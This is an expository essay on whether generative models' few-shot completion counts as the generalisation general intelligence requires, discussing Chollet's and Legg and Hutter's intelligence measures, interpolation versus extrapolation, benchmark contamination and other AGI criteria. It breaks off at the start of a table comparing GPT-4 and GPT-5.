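# Does generating new content from partial examples show the generalisation that general intelligence needs?

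## What does it mean to generate new content from partial examples, and what counts as generalising?

A generative model is a computer system, such as a chatbot or an image generator, that learns from a large collection of examples and then produces new items of the same sort. Many of these systems can also work from just a few examples, completing an alphabet from several letters of a typeface or solving a puzzle after being shown three solved ones. This matters to the debate about general intelligence, which here means the ability to cope with a wide range of problems, including ones that nobody prepared for. Learning from a few examples has long counted as a mark of human intelligence. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), critics once took the poor performance of older machine-learning systems on such tasks as evidence that people do more than recognise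 patterns. Machines now do well on many of these tasks, but whether this shows the generalisation that general intelligence needs depends on what they had already learned before they were given the few examples.

### Learning a distribution, then sampling from it

Suppose the photographs in a collection come from an unknown probability distribution that gives high probability to arrangements of pixels that look like photographs and almost none to television static. Nobody can write this distribution down, and developers have only a finite set of samples from it. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers use these samples to adjust the weights of a neural network (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) until the network's own distribution is close to the unknown one. A standard measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler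 divergence, which is the average, over real data, of log p_data(x) − log p_model(x). The first term does not depend on the network, so minimising the divergence amounts to making the training examples as probable as possible under the model. After training, generating something means drawing a sample from the model.

The two most important designs here are autoregressive models and diffusion models. An autoregressive model, the kind behind most chatbots, treats an item as a sequence and predicts each piece from the pieces before it. A diffusion model, common in image generation, learns to reverse a process that adds noise to training pictures step by step until only noise remains. It can then turn fresh noise into a new picture.

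A generative model uses a partial input as a condition on what it generates. *Generative Models* (2026) writes this as sampling from p_data(x | y), the distribution of items x that go with some given information y. The y may be a text prompt, a label, half a picture, three letters of a typeface, or a few pairs of inputs and outputs. *Statistical Inference via Generative Models* (2026) points out that filling in missing data is the same operation. It differs from ordinary regression, which mainly targets the average answer, because a generative model can learn the whole spread of answers. The same half-picture can therefore be completed in a different but equally plausible way each time. So a system with a good model of whole faces needs no separate ability to finish half a face.

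### What the weights hold and what the prompt adds

Training changes the weights of such a system. In use, the weights normally stay fixed, and the input supplies whatever is specific to the task. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, call this second process in-context learning. They tested GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion weights, by giving it worked examples of a task, typically 10 to 100, followed by an unsolved case. Without any change to its weights, the model could unscramble words, add three-digit numbers and use a made-up word in a sentence after a single definition. Brown and colleagues describe a slow outer loop of training that builds up skills, and a fast inner loop in which the model adapts to the task at hand or recognises it. Adapting to a task is very different from recognising it, and in a footnote they deliberately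 leave open which of the two happens.

The recognising kind has a statistical explanation. In *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a model trains on many tasks, and the examples in a prompt narrow down which task it faces. The ideal predictor weights each task by how well it fits the examples, then averages the tasks' answers using those weights. A few examples can achieve a lot because they only have to select among the training tasks, but the mix of those tasks also determines what the examples can reveal. When a model handles a new sequence from a task it met in training, *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) accordingly classes this as in-distribution generalisation. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) adds that in-context learning cannot work if the test tasks are totally unrelated to the training tasks.

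Small models sometimes do better than this ideal. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers, the network design behind most language models, on simple linear functions. Each task is a hidden list of ten numbers that turns inputs into outputs, and the model has to predict the next output from up to 50 input-output pairs. We can picture the tasks as points on a sphere, with training limited to those inside a cap around one pole. With a narrow cap, the model did well on new tasks inside it and badly elsewhere. Once the cap reached about 120 degrees from the pole, the error was low everywhere, including on the part of the sphere left out of training.

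The ideal predictor could never do that, because it gives tasks outside the cap no probability and can at best choose the nearest task inside. The transformers generalised because they did not fit their training tasks perfectly. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a similar effect during training. A simple learner with 16 training tasks first learned the average task, then approximated a general solution that also works on unseen tasks, and finally memorised the 16 tasks. The sphere result calls for some caution, because in ten dimensions a cap of 120 degrees covers about 94% of the surface. The unseen region was therefore small, although part of it lay directly opposite the pole.

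### Eight shapes

A toy example helps show what "new" can mean. Suppose a model learns from pictures of single shapes. Each shape is a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small, which gives eight combinations. The training set has many pictures of each of six combinations, in different positions, but none of the small blue triangle or the large red circle. The user requests a picture by choosing a form, a colour and a size.

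When prompted for a small red triangle, the model draws one in a position that no training picture shares. The picture is a new sample, but it still falls within the training distribution.

A small blue triangle is a new combination for a model that has seen small triangles, blue triangles and small blue circles, but never a triangle that is both small and blue. The model can draw one if it handles form, colour and size separately, but not if it has only stored six kinds of picture. Both solutions fit the data equally well and no training picture goes with this request, so the training objective doesn't favour either. An exact copy of the training distribution would give small blue triangles a probability of zero. The result depends on the design of the network and on how training happened to go.

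A square would be a new kind. The request form has no entry for it, so the only way to request one is to show the model a square and ask for, say, a small blue one. The model then has to get the shape from the example.

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, ran nearly this experiment on a diffusion model, with the same three attributes. Their training set was smaller than the toy example's: large red circles and the three classes that differ from them by one attribute. The model first learned to draw the training classes, then combinations one change away from a training class. Only around the fortieth pass through the data did it suddenly become able to draw the small blue triangle, which is two changes away from the nearest training class. They explain this by multiplying probabilities. If the chance of having acquired one skill by step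 t is 1 − (1 − p)^t, then the chance of having all n skills is that number raised to the power n, which stays near zero for longer and then climbs steeply. The choice of training classes also mattered a good deal. With a different set of four, in which the code for "small" occurred only with a triangle, the model drew small triangles when asked for small circles, and further training on an added class did not fix this.

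In November 2026, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues published a larger version in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* They crossed four shapes with eight colours and trained models on 75% (six in eight) of the combinations. The models got both shape and colour right on every withheld combination. With the total number of pictures fixed, more distinct combinations helped, while more pictures of each combination gave no consistent gain.

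The models did much worse on values outside the training range. After training on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels, they drew unseen sizes within that range correctly 96.8% of the time, but sizes beyond it only 51.5% of the time, and they failed at 27 pixels and above. For rotation, ten training runs that differed only in their random seed all learned to draw arrows at angles between 45 and 315 degrees. Four of them also drew every angle outside that range accurately, while the accuracy of three collapsed near the farthest angle. One would expect such variation where the training data don't determine the answer.

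A new combination of familiar parts can easily be mistaken for a new kind of thing. In *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026), a diffusion model receives one picture and has to produce more like it. One test uses coloured digits on coloured backgrounds, and training covers 120 of the 160 combinations. The training data includes every digit and every colour, though to an onlooker a success would look like learning a new symbol from a single example.

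### Degrees of generalisation

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by François Chollet, is the usual reference for sorting such cases. Chollet defines generalisation as the ability to handle situations or tasks that differ from those met before, and he ranks it by degree. The lowest level is no generalisation, as in a program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible position. Such a program faces no uncertainty, so it has nothing to generalise to.

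Local generalisation means handling new points from a known distribution, for a known task, after training on a dense sample of examples. Chollet's example is a classifier that distinguishes cats from dogs in photographs it has not seen. Broad generalisation covers a whole family of related tasks, including situations that the designers could not foresee. A robot that can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee would have it. Extreme generalisation means taking on new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019, Chollet could name only living things as examples of it, and he doubted that even the most advanced AI systems reached the broad level. He uses "general intelligence" to mean extreme generalisation within the range of things that humans deal with. He then built a formula based on how efficiently a system gains new skills.

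On this scale, the new sample is local generalisation. The new combination is harder to place, but it is probably near the local end too, since whoever laid out the grid knew all eight cells in advance. The square comes closer to broad generalisation, but the task is still drawing shapes. Extreme generalisation would be more like a shape-drawing system that turned out to be able to pick the odd one out from a row of figures. A very striking completion can therefore still rank low on the scale.

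Chollet also distinguishes two kinds of generalisation by who has not met the case before. System-centric generalisation requires the case to be new to the system. Developer-aware generalisation requires it to be new to the system's developers as well. The difference matters because developers build their own knowledge into a design. For example, when Sethi and colleagues fed the requested size into the network through a simple linear layer, the out-of-range score was 51.5%. Two encodings that are standard for marking word positions in language models gave 7.1% and 9.9%. For rotation, they supplied the sine and cosine of the angle, which put 359 degrees and 1 degree close together. Some of the credit for the successful runs therefore belongs to the developers, who knew that angles wrap around.

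Large language models raise the opposite difficulty, because their developers have not read all the training text, which is too long for anyone to read. A puzzle that is new to every developer may still have appeared in that text, so their surprise is poor evidence that it was new to the model.

### Inside and outside the data

People often say that current systems only interpolate between known cases, while intelligence has to extrapolate beyond them. This distinction can be made exact by treating each case as a point. The convex hull of the known points is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. A new point inside the hull counts as interpolation, and a new point outside it counts as extrapolation.

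Balestriero, Pesentí and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, applied this definition to the kind of data neural networks use. A greyscale image with d pixels is a point in d-dimensional space. For points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, a known theorem implies that, as d grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull of the samples unless there are more than 2^(d/2)/d of them. Taken at face value, this formula gives about eleven trillion samples for an image of ten by ten pixels (d = 100).

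The cause is that most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its boundary, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also points out. In 100 dimensions, the outermost 5% of a ball's radius holds more than 99% of its volume. Balestriero and colleagues checked three standard image collections and found that the share of test pictures inside the hull of the training data fell towards zero as they included more pixels. The share remained low in a trained network's internal representation. When they used 30 of its 512 dimensions, 14% of handwritten digits lay inside the hull, as did at most 1% of pictures from the other two collections. Networks classify pictures outside the hull very well. If nearly every success therefore counts as extrapolation, the term doesn't help distinguish one kind of success from another.

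Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, agrees about the geometry but rejects the conclusion because he objects to the choice of space. He compressed the internal activity of small image classifiers to eight or even four coordinates with almost no loss of accuracy, and in those coordinates most test pictures lie inside the training hull. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) takes a middle position, reporting that every test picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, is outside the training hull but not very far from it.

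Both sides can be right because whether a case is interpolation or extrapolation depends on the coordinates. If training included circles of radius 12 and 13, a circle of radius 12.5 lies between them when described by its radius, but its picture lies outside the hull of the training pictures, since averaging the two neighbouring pictures gives a blurred grey ring rather than a clean edge. The eight toy combinations can be written as the corners of a cube. No corner lies inside the hull of the other seven, so the small blue triangle is an extrapolation even if training includes all the others. Sethi and colleagues call the same sort of case interpolation, because each separate value is within its range.

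Bonnasse-Gahot found that measures of how close a test picture is to the training examples track accuracy better than whether the picture falls inside their convex hull. But closeness is a matter of degree, and judging it requires some view of which differences matter and knowledge of what the training data contain.

### Three examples and millions of relatives

This last requirement is hard to meet for the largest models. Researchers call it contamination when test items, or close variants of them, appear in the training data. Verbatim copies are fairly easy to find, but variants are not. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose makers publish that data. They looked for "semantic duplicates", items that pose the same problem in different words. They found at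 least one for 76% of the test problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, and for all of those in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Seven filtering methods, several copied from major model releases, together removed about 11% of the CodeForces duplicates they had found and under 1% of the MBPP ones.

Close variants of test items in the training data also affect scores. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworked versions of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories. Accuracy on the held-out half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, but accuracy on a related detective-story test did not change. They call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the gain extends to unseen items of the same test but not beyond it. The evidence for that limit is weaker than the evidence for the gain, because the model scored close to chance on the detective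 stories from the start. In the programming case, the gain did carry over to a second coding test, where the score rose from 55% to 67%. Scores are therefore still worth something when the training data contains close variants of test items, but it is hard to say what they measure.

One way around this is to invent new material. *CL-bench* (2026) has models learn from documents such as the laws of a fictional legal system, so that the knowledge they need is new. It acknowledges that the reasoning needed to apply those laws is already in the model.

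A system that has already learned a million related tasks may need three examples only to identify which task it faces. Picking one of a million equally likely tasks takes about twenty bits of information, and three drawn letters or three solved puzzles can easily contain more than that. Another system might work out the rule from the three examples alone. Both would give the same answer, so an observer who saw only the examples and the answer could not tell which system had produced it.

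## How do formal measures of intelligence separate learning ability from skill?

Two mathematical definitions of intelligence treat prior knowledge in opposite ways. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes a score that depends only on how well an agent performs, so knowing the answers beforehand raises it. Chollet's 2019 formula divides by the knowledge and training that a system needed, so if two systems give the same answer, the one that knew more of it beforehand scores lower.

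### Reward in every possible environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI theorists who later worked at Google DeepMind, start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. To make this exact, they let an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent answers with an action. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and pays the agent for guessing the number of heads. An agent's score is

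Υ(π) = Σ_{μ∈E} 2^(−K(μ)) · V_μ^π

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V_μ^π is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Σ means the sum over all environments in E, and Υ is the resulting score.

Each additional bit of description halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. The weights have to differ, because infinitely many equal weights can't add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter base their weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that intelligence tests rely on it too. A test-taker who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 is expected to answer 10, although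 a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

An agent must do well in many different environments to get a high score. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low, because chess is a complex environment with a small weight and the machine could do nothing else. A simple agent that keeps a table of which actions have paid off would score higher, because almost every environment has some regularity that such a table captures.

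The score also depends on how fast an agent learns. In one environment that Legg and Hutter describe, the agent earns a reward whenever it switches between two actions, and the reward halves each round. An agent that earns nothing in the first five rounds can collect at most 1/32 of the total. But the score only counts rewards from the first round onward, and the formula has no term for what the agent knew before then, the training that gave it this knowledge, or the computation it uses.

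Legg and Hutter accept that their measure would give a high score even to an absurdly large table of precomputed answers, provided it worked in enough environments. They argue that we do not normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller.

That is a good reason for leaving out brain size and computing power, but a weaker one for leaving out prior knowledge. They write that coping with a hard problem straight away is a sign of experience rather than intelligence. Yet in their formula, an agent that has to work out the answers scores lower than one that starts with them, because it loses reward while it learns.

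### Weights that depend on the machine

Nobody can compute this score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter therefore present it as a definition, and suggest approximating it by testing agents on a random sample of simulated environments. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on such an approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They describe the score as computable only in the limit of ever better approximations, which they say makes a practical test hard to build.

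A second problem is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or more exactly the "reference machine" that runs it. Switching machines changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which matters little for long programs. But this formula uses complexity as an exponent, so a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand. Legg and Hutter knew that a new machine could change the ranking of agents, but expected the effect to be minor for capable agents and simple machines.

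In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score. They considered AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when it and the score use the same reference machine. They described an environment where the action AIXI tries first leads to zero reward forever, and any other first action leads to full reward forever. On a suitably chosen reference machine, the program for this environment is so short that it carries 99.9% of the total weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while every agent that begins differently scores at least 0.999. By a related construction, any behaviour that a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter had helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

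Leike and Hutter call these contrived machines unnatural. But ruling them out would require an agreed account of which machines are natural, and the attempt they describe to find one failed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights.

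### Buying skill

Chollet's main complaint applies to any score based on performance alone, even one whose weights everyone accepts. He argues that developers can raise a system's skill at a task as much as they like without making it any better at generalising, either by building in prior knowledge, as Deep Blue's programmers did for chess, or by adding training data.

He illustrates the second way with a table that stores situations together with the right action for each. In a new situation, the program looks up the nearest stored one and copies its action. How well the program generalises depends entirely on how it measures nearness, and more data does not change that. But if the developers can generate unlimited data, as they can for a video game, they can fill the table until any situation that might come up is close to a stored one, and the program then plays superbly but still cannot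 do anything else.

His real-world example is OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably. It had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters out of more than 100.

Skill is a much better sign of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and probably could have learned many other things instead. This inference fails for a machine that acquired its skill in a different way. If an engineer writes a program that solves one kind of IQ test question, Chollet attributes the intelligence to the engineer.

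The lookup table proves that high skill is possible with very little generalisation, but not that trained neural networks work like lookup tables. In 2019 Chollet thought the evidence suggested they do, though he allowed that later methods might generalise more strongly. He argued that high scores alone could never show that a system generalises well, because developers can obtain the same score from one that doesn't.

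### Chollet's formula, step by step

Chollet first separates the system that learns a task from the program that performs it. A task produces situations, such as chess positions, and scores the responses to them. An intelligent system learns about the task and produces a skill program, which turns situations into responses. For example, an algorithm that trains networks to play video games is an intelligent system, and a network it has trained for one game is a skill program.

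During training, the system receives situations and feedback, updates itself and produces new skill programs. The sequence of situations, responses and feedback is the curriculum. The last skill program then runs alone in the evaluation phase. Its skill is its average total score over all possible runs of the evaluation. The task counts as solved when that skill reaches a threshold θ.

Chollet's measure also uses algorithmic complexity, which Legg and Hutter call K. He writes H(s) for the length of the shortest program that outputs a string s, and H(s | t) for the length of the shortest program that does so given t as input. Since a program is a string, H can also describe how much must be added to one program to obtain another.

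Now let Sol be the shortest skill program that reaches the threshold in the evaluation, and let TrainSol be the shortest one that does as well as possible on the training situations. The generalisation difficulty of the task is

GD = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol)

Generalisation difficulty is 0 if the simplest program that fits the training cases also passes the evaluation, and close to 1 if that program is no help. Chollet's text describes it as the fraction of the solution that the training solution "explains", but his formula gives the fraction left unexplained. The formula must be the intended version, because Chollet also says that a task has zero difficulty when the training solution already suffices.

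He gives a small example with labelled points on a line. In training, −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". One of the shortest programs that fits both is "true if x is above zero". The test point, −0.1, is labelled "true", so the short program gets it wrong. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. The task therefore has some generalisation difficulty, because the short program leaves out information from the training data that is needed to label the test point.

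This first version ignores what the system knew at the start. A developer-aware version also gives the program the system in its initial state, written IS₀, for free:

GD_IS = H(Sol | TrainSol, IS₀) / H(Sol)

Priors are the share of the solution that the initial system already supplies:

P = (H(Sol) − H(Sol | IS₀)) / H(Sol)

The paper makes the opposite slip here, because the formula gives the explained share while part of the accompanying sentence describes the length of program still needed. Only knowledge relevant to the task counts, so a system loses little by knowing a lot about other things.

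Experience is what the training data add. At each step t, the system is in state IS_t and receives some data, and the amount of experience is

E_t = H(Sol | IS_t) − H(Sol | IS_t, data_t)

Each step counts for as much as an ideal learner in the same state could have found out about the solution from it. Adding up all the steps and dividing by H(Sol) gives the total, E. Noise adds nothing to E, and repetition adds to it only if the system has not yet absorbed the material. If a fast learner picks up enough in ten steps and a slow learner needs a hundred, the slow learner's remaining ninety steps count as experience, though the same steps would add nothing for the fast learner.

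With some subscripts left out, the intelligence of a system over a chosen scope of tasks is

I = Avg_{T∈scope} [ ω_T · θ_T · Σ_C P_C · GD_IS / (P + E) ]

For each task T, the formula sums over every curriculum C that brings the system up to the skill threshold θ_T. Each curriculum contributes its difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience, multiplied by P_C, the probability that the curriculum occurs. Curricula that end in failure contribute nothing, so a system that learns the task only half the time loses part of its score. The formula then multiplies the sum by θ_T and by ω_T, the value the measurer places on solving the task, and averages the results over all tasks in the scope. Chollet also gives a second version, which uses the highest skill the system can reach instead of a fixed threshold.

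### Two systems with the same skill

An invented example shows how the formula separates learning from skill. Two systems reach the same threshold on a single task every time. The threshold and the value of the task are both 1, and the shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. System A starts with 100 of these bits and gets 200 from training, while system B starts with 500 and gets 300. For both, neither the starting system nor the training solution supplies 400 of the bits.

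| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Skill reached | 1 | 1 |
| Developer-aware difficulty | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Priors | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Experience | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Score | 0.4 / 0.3 ≈ 1.33 | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 |

A test of skill would rate the two systems equally, but A scores more than twice as high on Chollet's formula. Neither system has obtained all 1,000 bits, which is possible because a system may reach the threshold with a program other than the shortest one.

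Prior knowledge (P) lowers the score in two ways. It increases the denominator, and it limits the numerator, because whatever the initial system supplies cannot count as difficulty. Developer-aware difficulty therefore cannot exceed 1 − P. If a system starts with 90% of the solution, the difficulty is at most 0.1, so the system cannot score above 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11, even if it needs no training.

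Using more training data to increase a system's skill also fails to raise its score. If the developers extend the training until it covers every situation in the evaluation, the simplest program that fits the training also passes the evaluation. The difficulty then falls to zero, and so does the score, however well the system performs.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula handles simplicity very differently from Legg and Hutter's. In the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the shortest program that fits the given numbers also predicts the next one. The formula therefore assigns the problem zero difficulty, and solving it adds nothing to a system's score. The same is true of any puzzle whose rule is the shortest program that reproduces the worked examples.

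Chollet admits that this may seem counter-intuitive but argues that preparing for an uncertain future takes more than a compact summary of the past. A ten-year-old who had learned only the simplest way to get as many sweets as possible would be badly prepared for later life. This argument works well for the points on the line but is less persuasive for puzzles, where the simplest rule may be right and still be very hard to find.

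Chollet's formula counts the information a system uses to find a rule, but not the computation. A system that tests a billion candidate programs can therefore score as high as one that finds the rule immediately. Chollet lists computation, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that others could add, but considers information efficiency the most useful for research.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, raises two other objections to equating intelligence with efficient learning. Many studies find that children learn better than adults, so under this definition human intelligence would decline with age. Computers can also memorise hundreds of thousands of items quickly, so they would count as far more intelligent than people.

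The second objection does not apply to Chollet's formula, because memorising quickly saves time and the formula measures information. It is less clear whether children would score higher than adults. Children score only on tasks where they reach the threshold, and a five-year-old will not reach it in algebra, so the result depends on the tasks and thresholds chosen.

Chen's point about learning curves is stronger, since their shapes differ across tasks and learners. One system may reach modest skill sooner than another but take longer to reach high skill. Chollet's fixed skill threshold lets us compare the two, but a different threshold can reverse the result.

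### Using a formula that nobody can compute

Like Legg and Hutter's score, Chollet's formula can't be computed exactly because it is built from algorithmic complexity. The choice of reference machine usually matters less in Chollet's formula, because the complexities appear in ratios and not as exponents. For a solution of 1,000 bits, a difference of ten bits changes a ratio by only one or two hundredths. But a new machine can also change which program is the shortest. If the new shortest program fits the training cases but fails the test, the task's measured difficulty can rise from zero to a high value.

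Chollet offers the formula as a guide for research and test design, not as the one true definition of intelligence, and thinks that computable approximations could serve as a target. He says that measuring all of a system's prior knowledge would be impractical, so he advises comparing only systems that can learn the same tasks and start with similar knowledge, and seeing which needs less experience to reach a fixed level of skill. He also says that a test should state what knowledge it assumes. For a comparison with people, this should be close to what humans are born with, such as a basic grasp of objects, numbers and space. He designed ARC, a set of grid puzzles, along these lines.

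This replaces an uncomputable quantity with something one can at least count, such as the number of training examples. The comparison depends mostly on both sides having similar knowledge, though. A laboratory can meet that condition fairly easily by training two networks on the same data, but it is very hard to meet when comparing a person with a model trained on much of the internet.

### Human tasks as the yardstick

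The formula also needs a scope, meaning a set of tasks and a value for each. Chollet chooses tasks that matter to humans, and rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to put all intelligence on one absolute scale. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who are good at one of running, swimming and climbing tend to be good at the others, but no human body is fit for the surface of Venus. He thinks the mind is specialised in the same way. People are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, but when they are asked for the longest route, they do worse than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point.

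Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, agree that human cognition is specialised and conclude that the word "general" should be dropped. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is among the best human chess players ever and still loses to ordinary chess programs. They suggest that people seem general to themselves because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. They consider Chollet inconsistent for calling human intelligence general while admitting that it is general only in a limited sense.

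They reject Legg and Hutter's definition for a different reason. They argue that no system with finite resources could do well in all computable environments. This is right in practice, but Leike and Hutter proved that computable agents can, in theory, come arbitrarily close to the maximum score. An agent only has to do well early on, and it can store the right moves in a table. The table would be impractically large, and filling it would require knowing what AIXI does, which no program can compute.

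Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this line of argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and within those limits can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Chollet's measure depends only on how efficiently a brain learns with the resources it has, and we can infer little about that from what it could learn with unlimited resources.

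Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as a replacement for general intelligence. A system would have it if it could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They say this is closest to Chollet's definition, but they object to using humans as the benchmark. They propose measuring how quickly a system acquires new skills.

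Goldfeder and colleagues disagree with Chollet less than it seems. Chollet had already written that the human mind is not adapted to most conceivable tasks, and that the scope could in principle extend beyond human tasks. He keeps to human tasks because they are the only scope that researchers can currently assess in a meaningful way. His formula would work for a wider scope if somebody assigned values to the additional tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues need such values too, since they count only tasks that have utility, and they leave utility undefined. Their measure also has a weakness that Chollet's was designed to avoid. Developers can use prior knowledge to increase a system's learning speed, just as they can use it to increase skill, because a system that already knows most of a task will learn the rest quickly.

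### Finishing an alphabet

How Chollet's formula applies to a generative model that completes a typeface depends on what counts as the intelligent system. If it is the training algorithm, as in his video-game example, then the finished network is only a skill program. Drawing the missing letters shows how skilled the network is, and any intelligence belongs to the process that produced the network. Chen takes a similar view of most AI systems, saying that they learn during training and then repeat what they learned.

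In-context learning allows a second reading, in which the trained network is the system, the sample letters are its curriculum, and the missing letters are the evaluation. Whatever the network learned from other typefaces counts as priors, because its weights are part of its initial state. That earlier training could instead count as experience, but it would still be in the denominator.

On the second reading, the two versions of generalisation difficulty give different values. Suppose the model is given the letters a to e and has to draw the other 21. The shortest program that reproduces five letters contains almost nothing about the shape of a g or a k, so the plain difficulty is high. But a network trained on thousands of typefaces already contains the shape of every letter and the usual ways that features such as thickness and serifs carry over from one letter to the next. It needs little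 more information to draw the missing letters, so the developer-aware difficulty is low. If the network starts with 95% of the solution, its score on this task cannot exceed 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.05, however good the letters look.

A large training set does not by itself prove a low score, because only knowledge relevant to the task counts. A model trained on trillions of words may know almost nothing about a script that somebody invented last week. People also bring a lot of prior knowledge to the task. An experienced designer, for example, has studied hundreds of typefaces, and nobody has a way to measure how much that knowledge contributes.

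Comparing machines with each other is easier. A researcher could train two models on the same typefaces, set a standard for the finished alphabet, and count how many sample letters each model needs to meet it. The researcher could also test a single model on an invented alphabet and count how many more sample letters it needs than for the familiar one.

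## What other criteria for general intelligence go beyond test scores?

Chollet's formula is one of several attempts to specify what general intelligence requires beyond a high score on a particular test. Cognitive scientists have listed the kinds of learning that human intelligence seems to depend on, and AI researchers have defined profiles of human abilities and levels of performance. A system that finishes an alphabet from a few letters would earn much more credit under some of these criteria than under others.

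### Ingredients of human learning

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman argue that machines will need certain ingredients of human thought, even if they score well on tests without them. Three of these concern learning. Compositionality means building new ideas from familiar parts. A causal model represents how something came about, such as the pen strokes that produced a written letter, as well as how it looks. Learning to learn means that earlier tasks make later ones easier.

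Lake and colleagues use generation from a single example as one of their main tests. A person who sees one unfamiliar handwritten character can recognise other instances of it, draw new ones, break it into parts and invent further characters in the same style. The researchers take the ability to do all four as a sign that the person has learned a concept, so by their criterion a system that can only draw the missing letters of an alphabet gives weaker evidence of having learned one.

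"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" uses a video game, Frostbite, as its other main test. Someone who has learned the game can immediately play for a new goal, such as the lowest possible score, because they know how the game works. A network trained to collect points would have to be retrained for the new goal.

This approach produces no overall score, so researchers have to design a test for each ingredient and then argue about what the result means. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) maintains that rising benchmark scores are no evidence that systems meet the structural requirements of general intelligence, because existing benchmarks do not cover them all. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) warns against the opposite mistake of inferring from a failure that an ability is missing altogether, since abilities come in degrees and people differ in them too.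 One group of researchers made this mistake when they concluded that "reasoning" models do not think because the models failed enlarged versions of logic puzzles.

A system can have an ingredient of general intelligence, such as compositionality, to a greater or lesser degree. The diffusion model that Okawa and colleagues trained had some compositionality, because it could combine form, colour and size in new ways, but only within a grid of eight combinations. A list of these ingredients therefore needs a scale for each one.

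### Scales that predict success

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by Lexin Zhou, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, describes 18 scales for rating the demands of a task, including logical reasoning, knowledge of a field and how unusual the task is. A language model rates each test item on every scale. A system's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

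Zhou and colleagues built profiles of 15 language models from 63 tasks and used the ratings to predict which items a model would get right. Their predictions were better than those of methods that used only the items' text, especially for new tasks and benchmarks. This is a useful check because a profile that predicts success on unseen tasks must capture more than the scores it came from.

On these scales, the credit for finishing an alphabet depends on how demanding the task is. An ordinary typeface would be an easy case and an invented script a harder one. But a rating of how unusual a task looks may not match how rare it was in a particular model's training data, and measuring that rarity would require searching the data.

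### A profile of ten abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They chose ten broad abilities using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which psychologists developed over decades by studying which test scores rise and fall together. They gave each ability ten points and adapted human tests to measure it.

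| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
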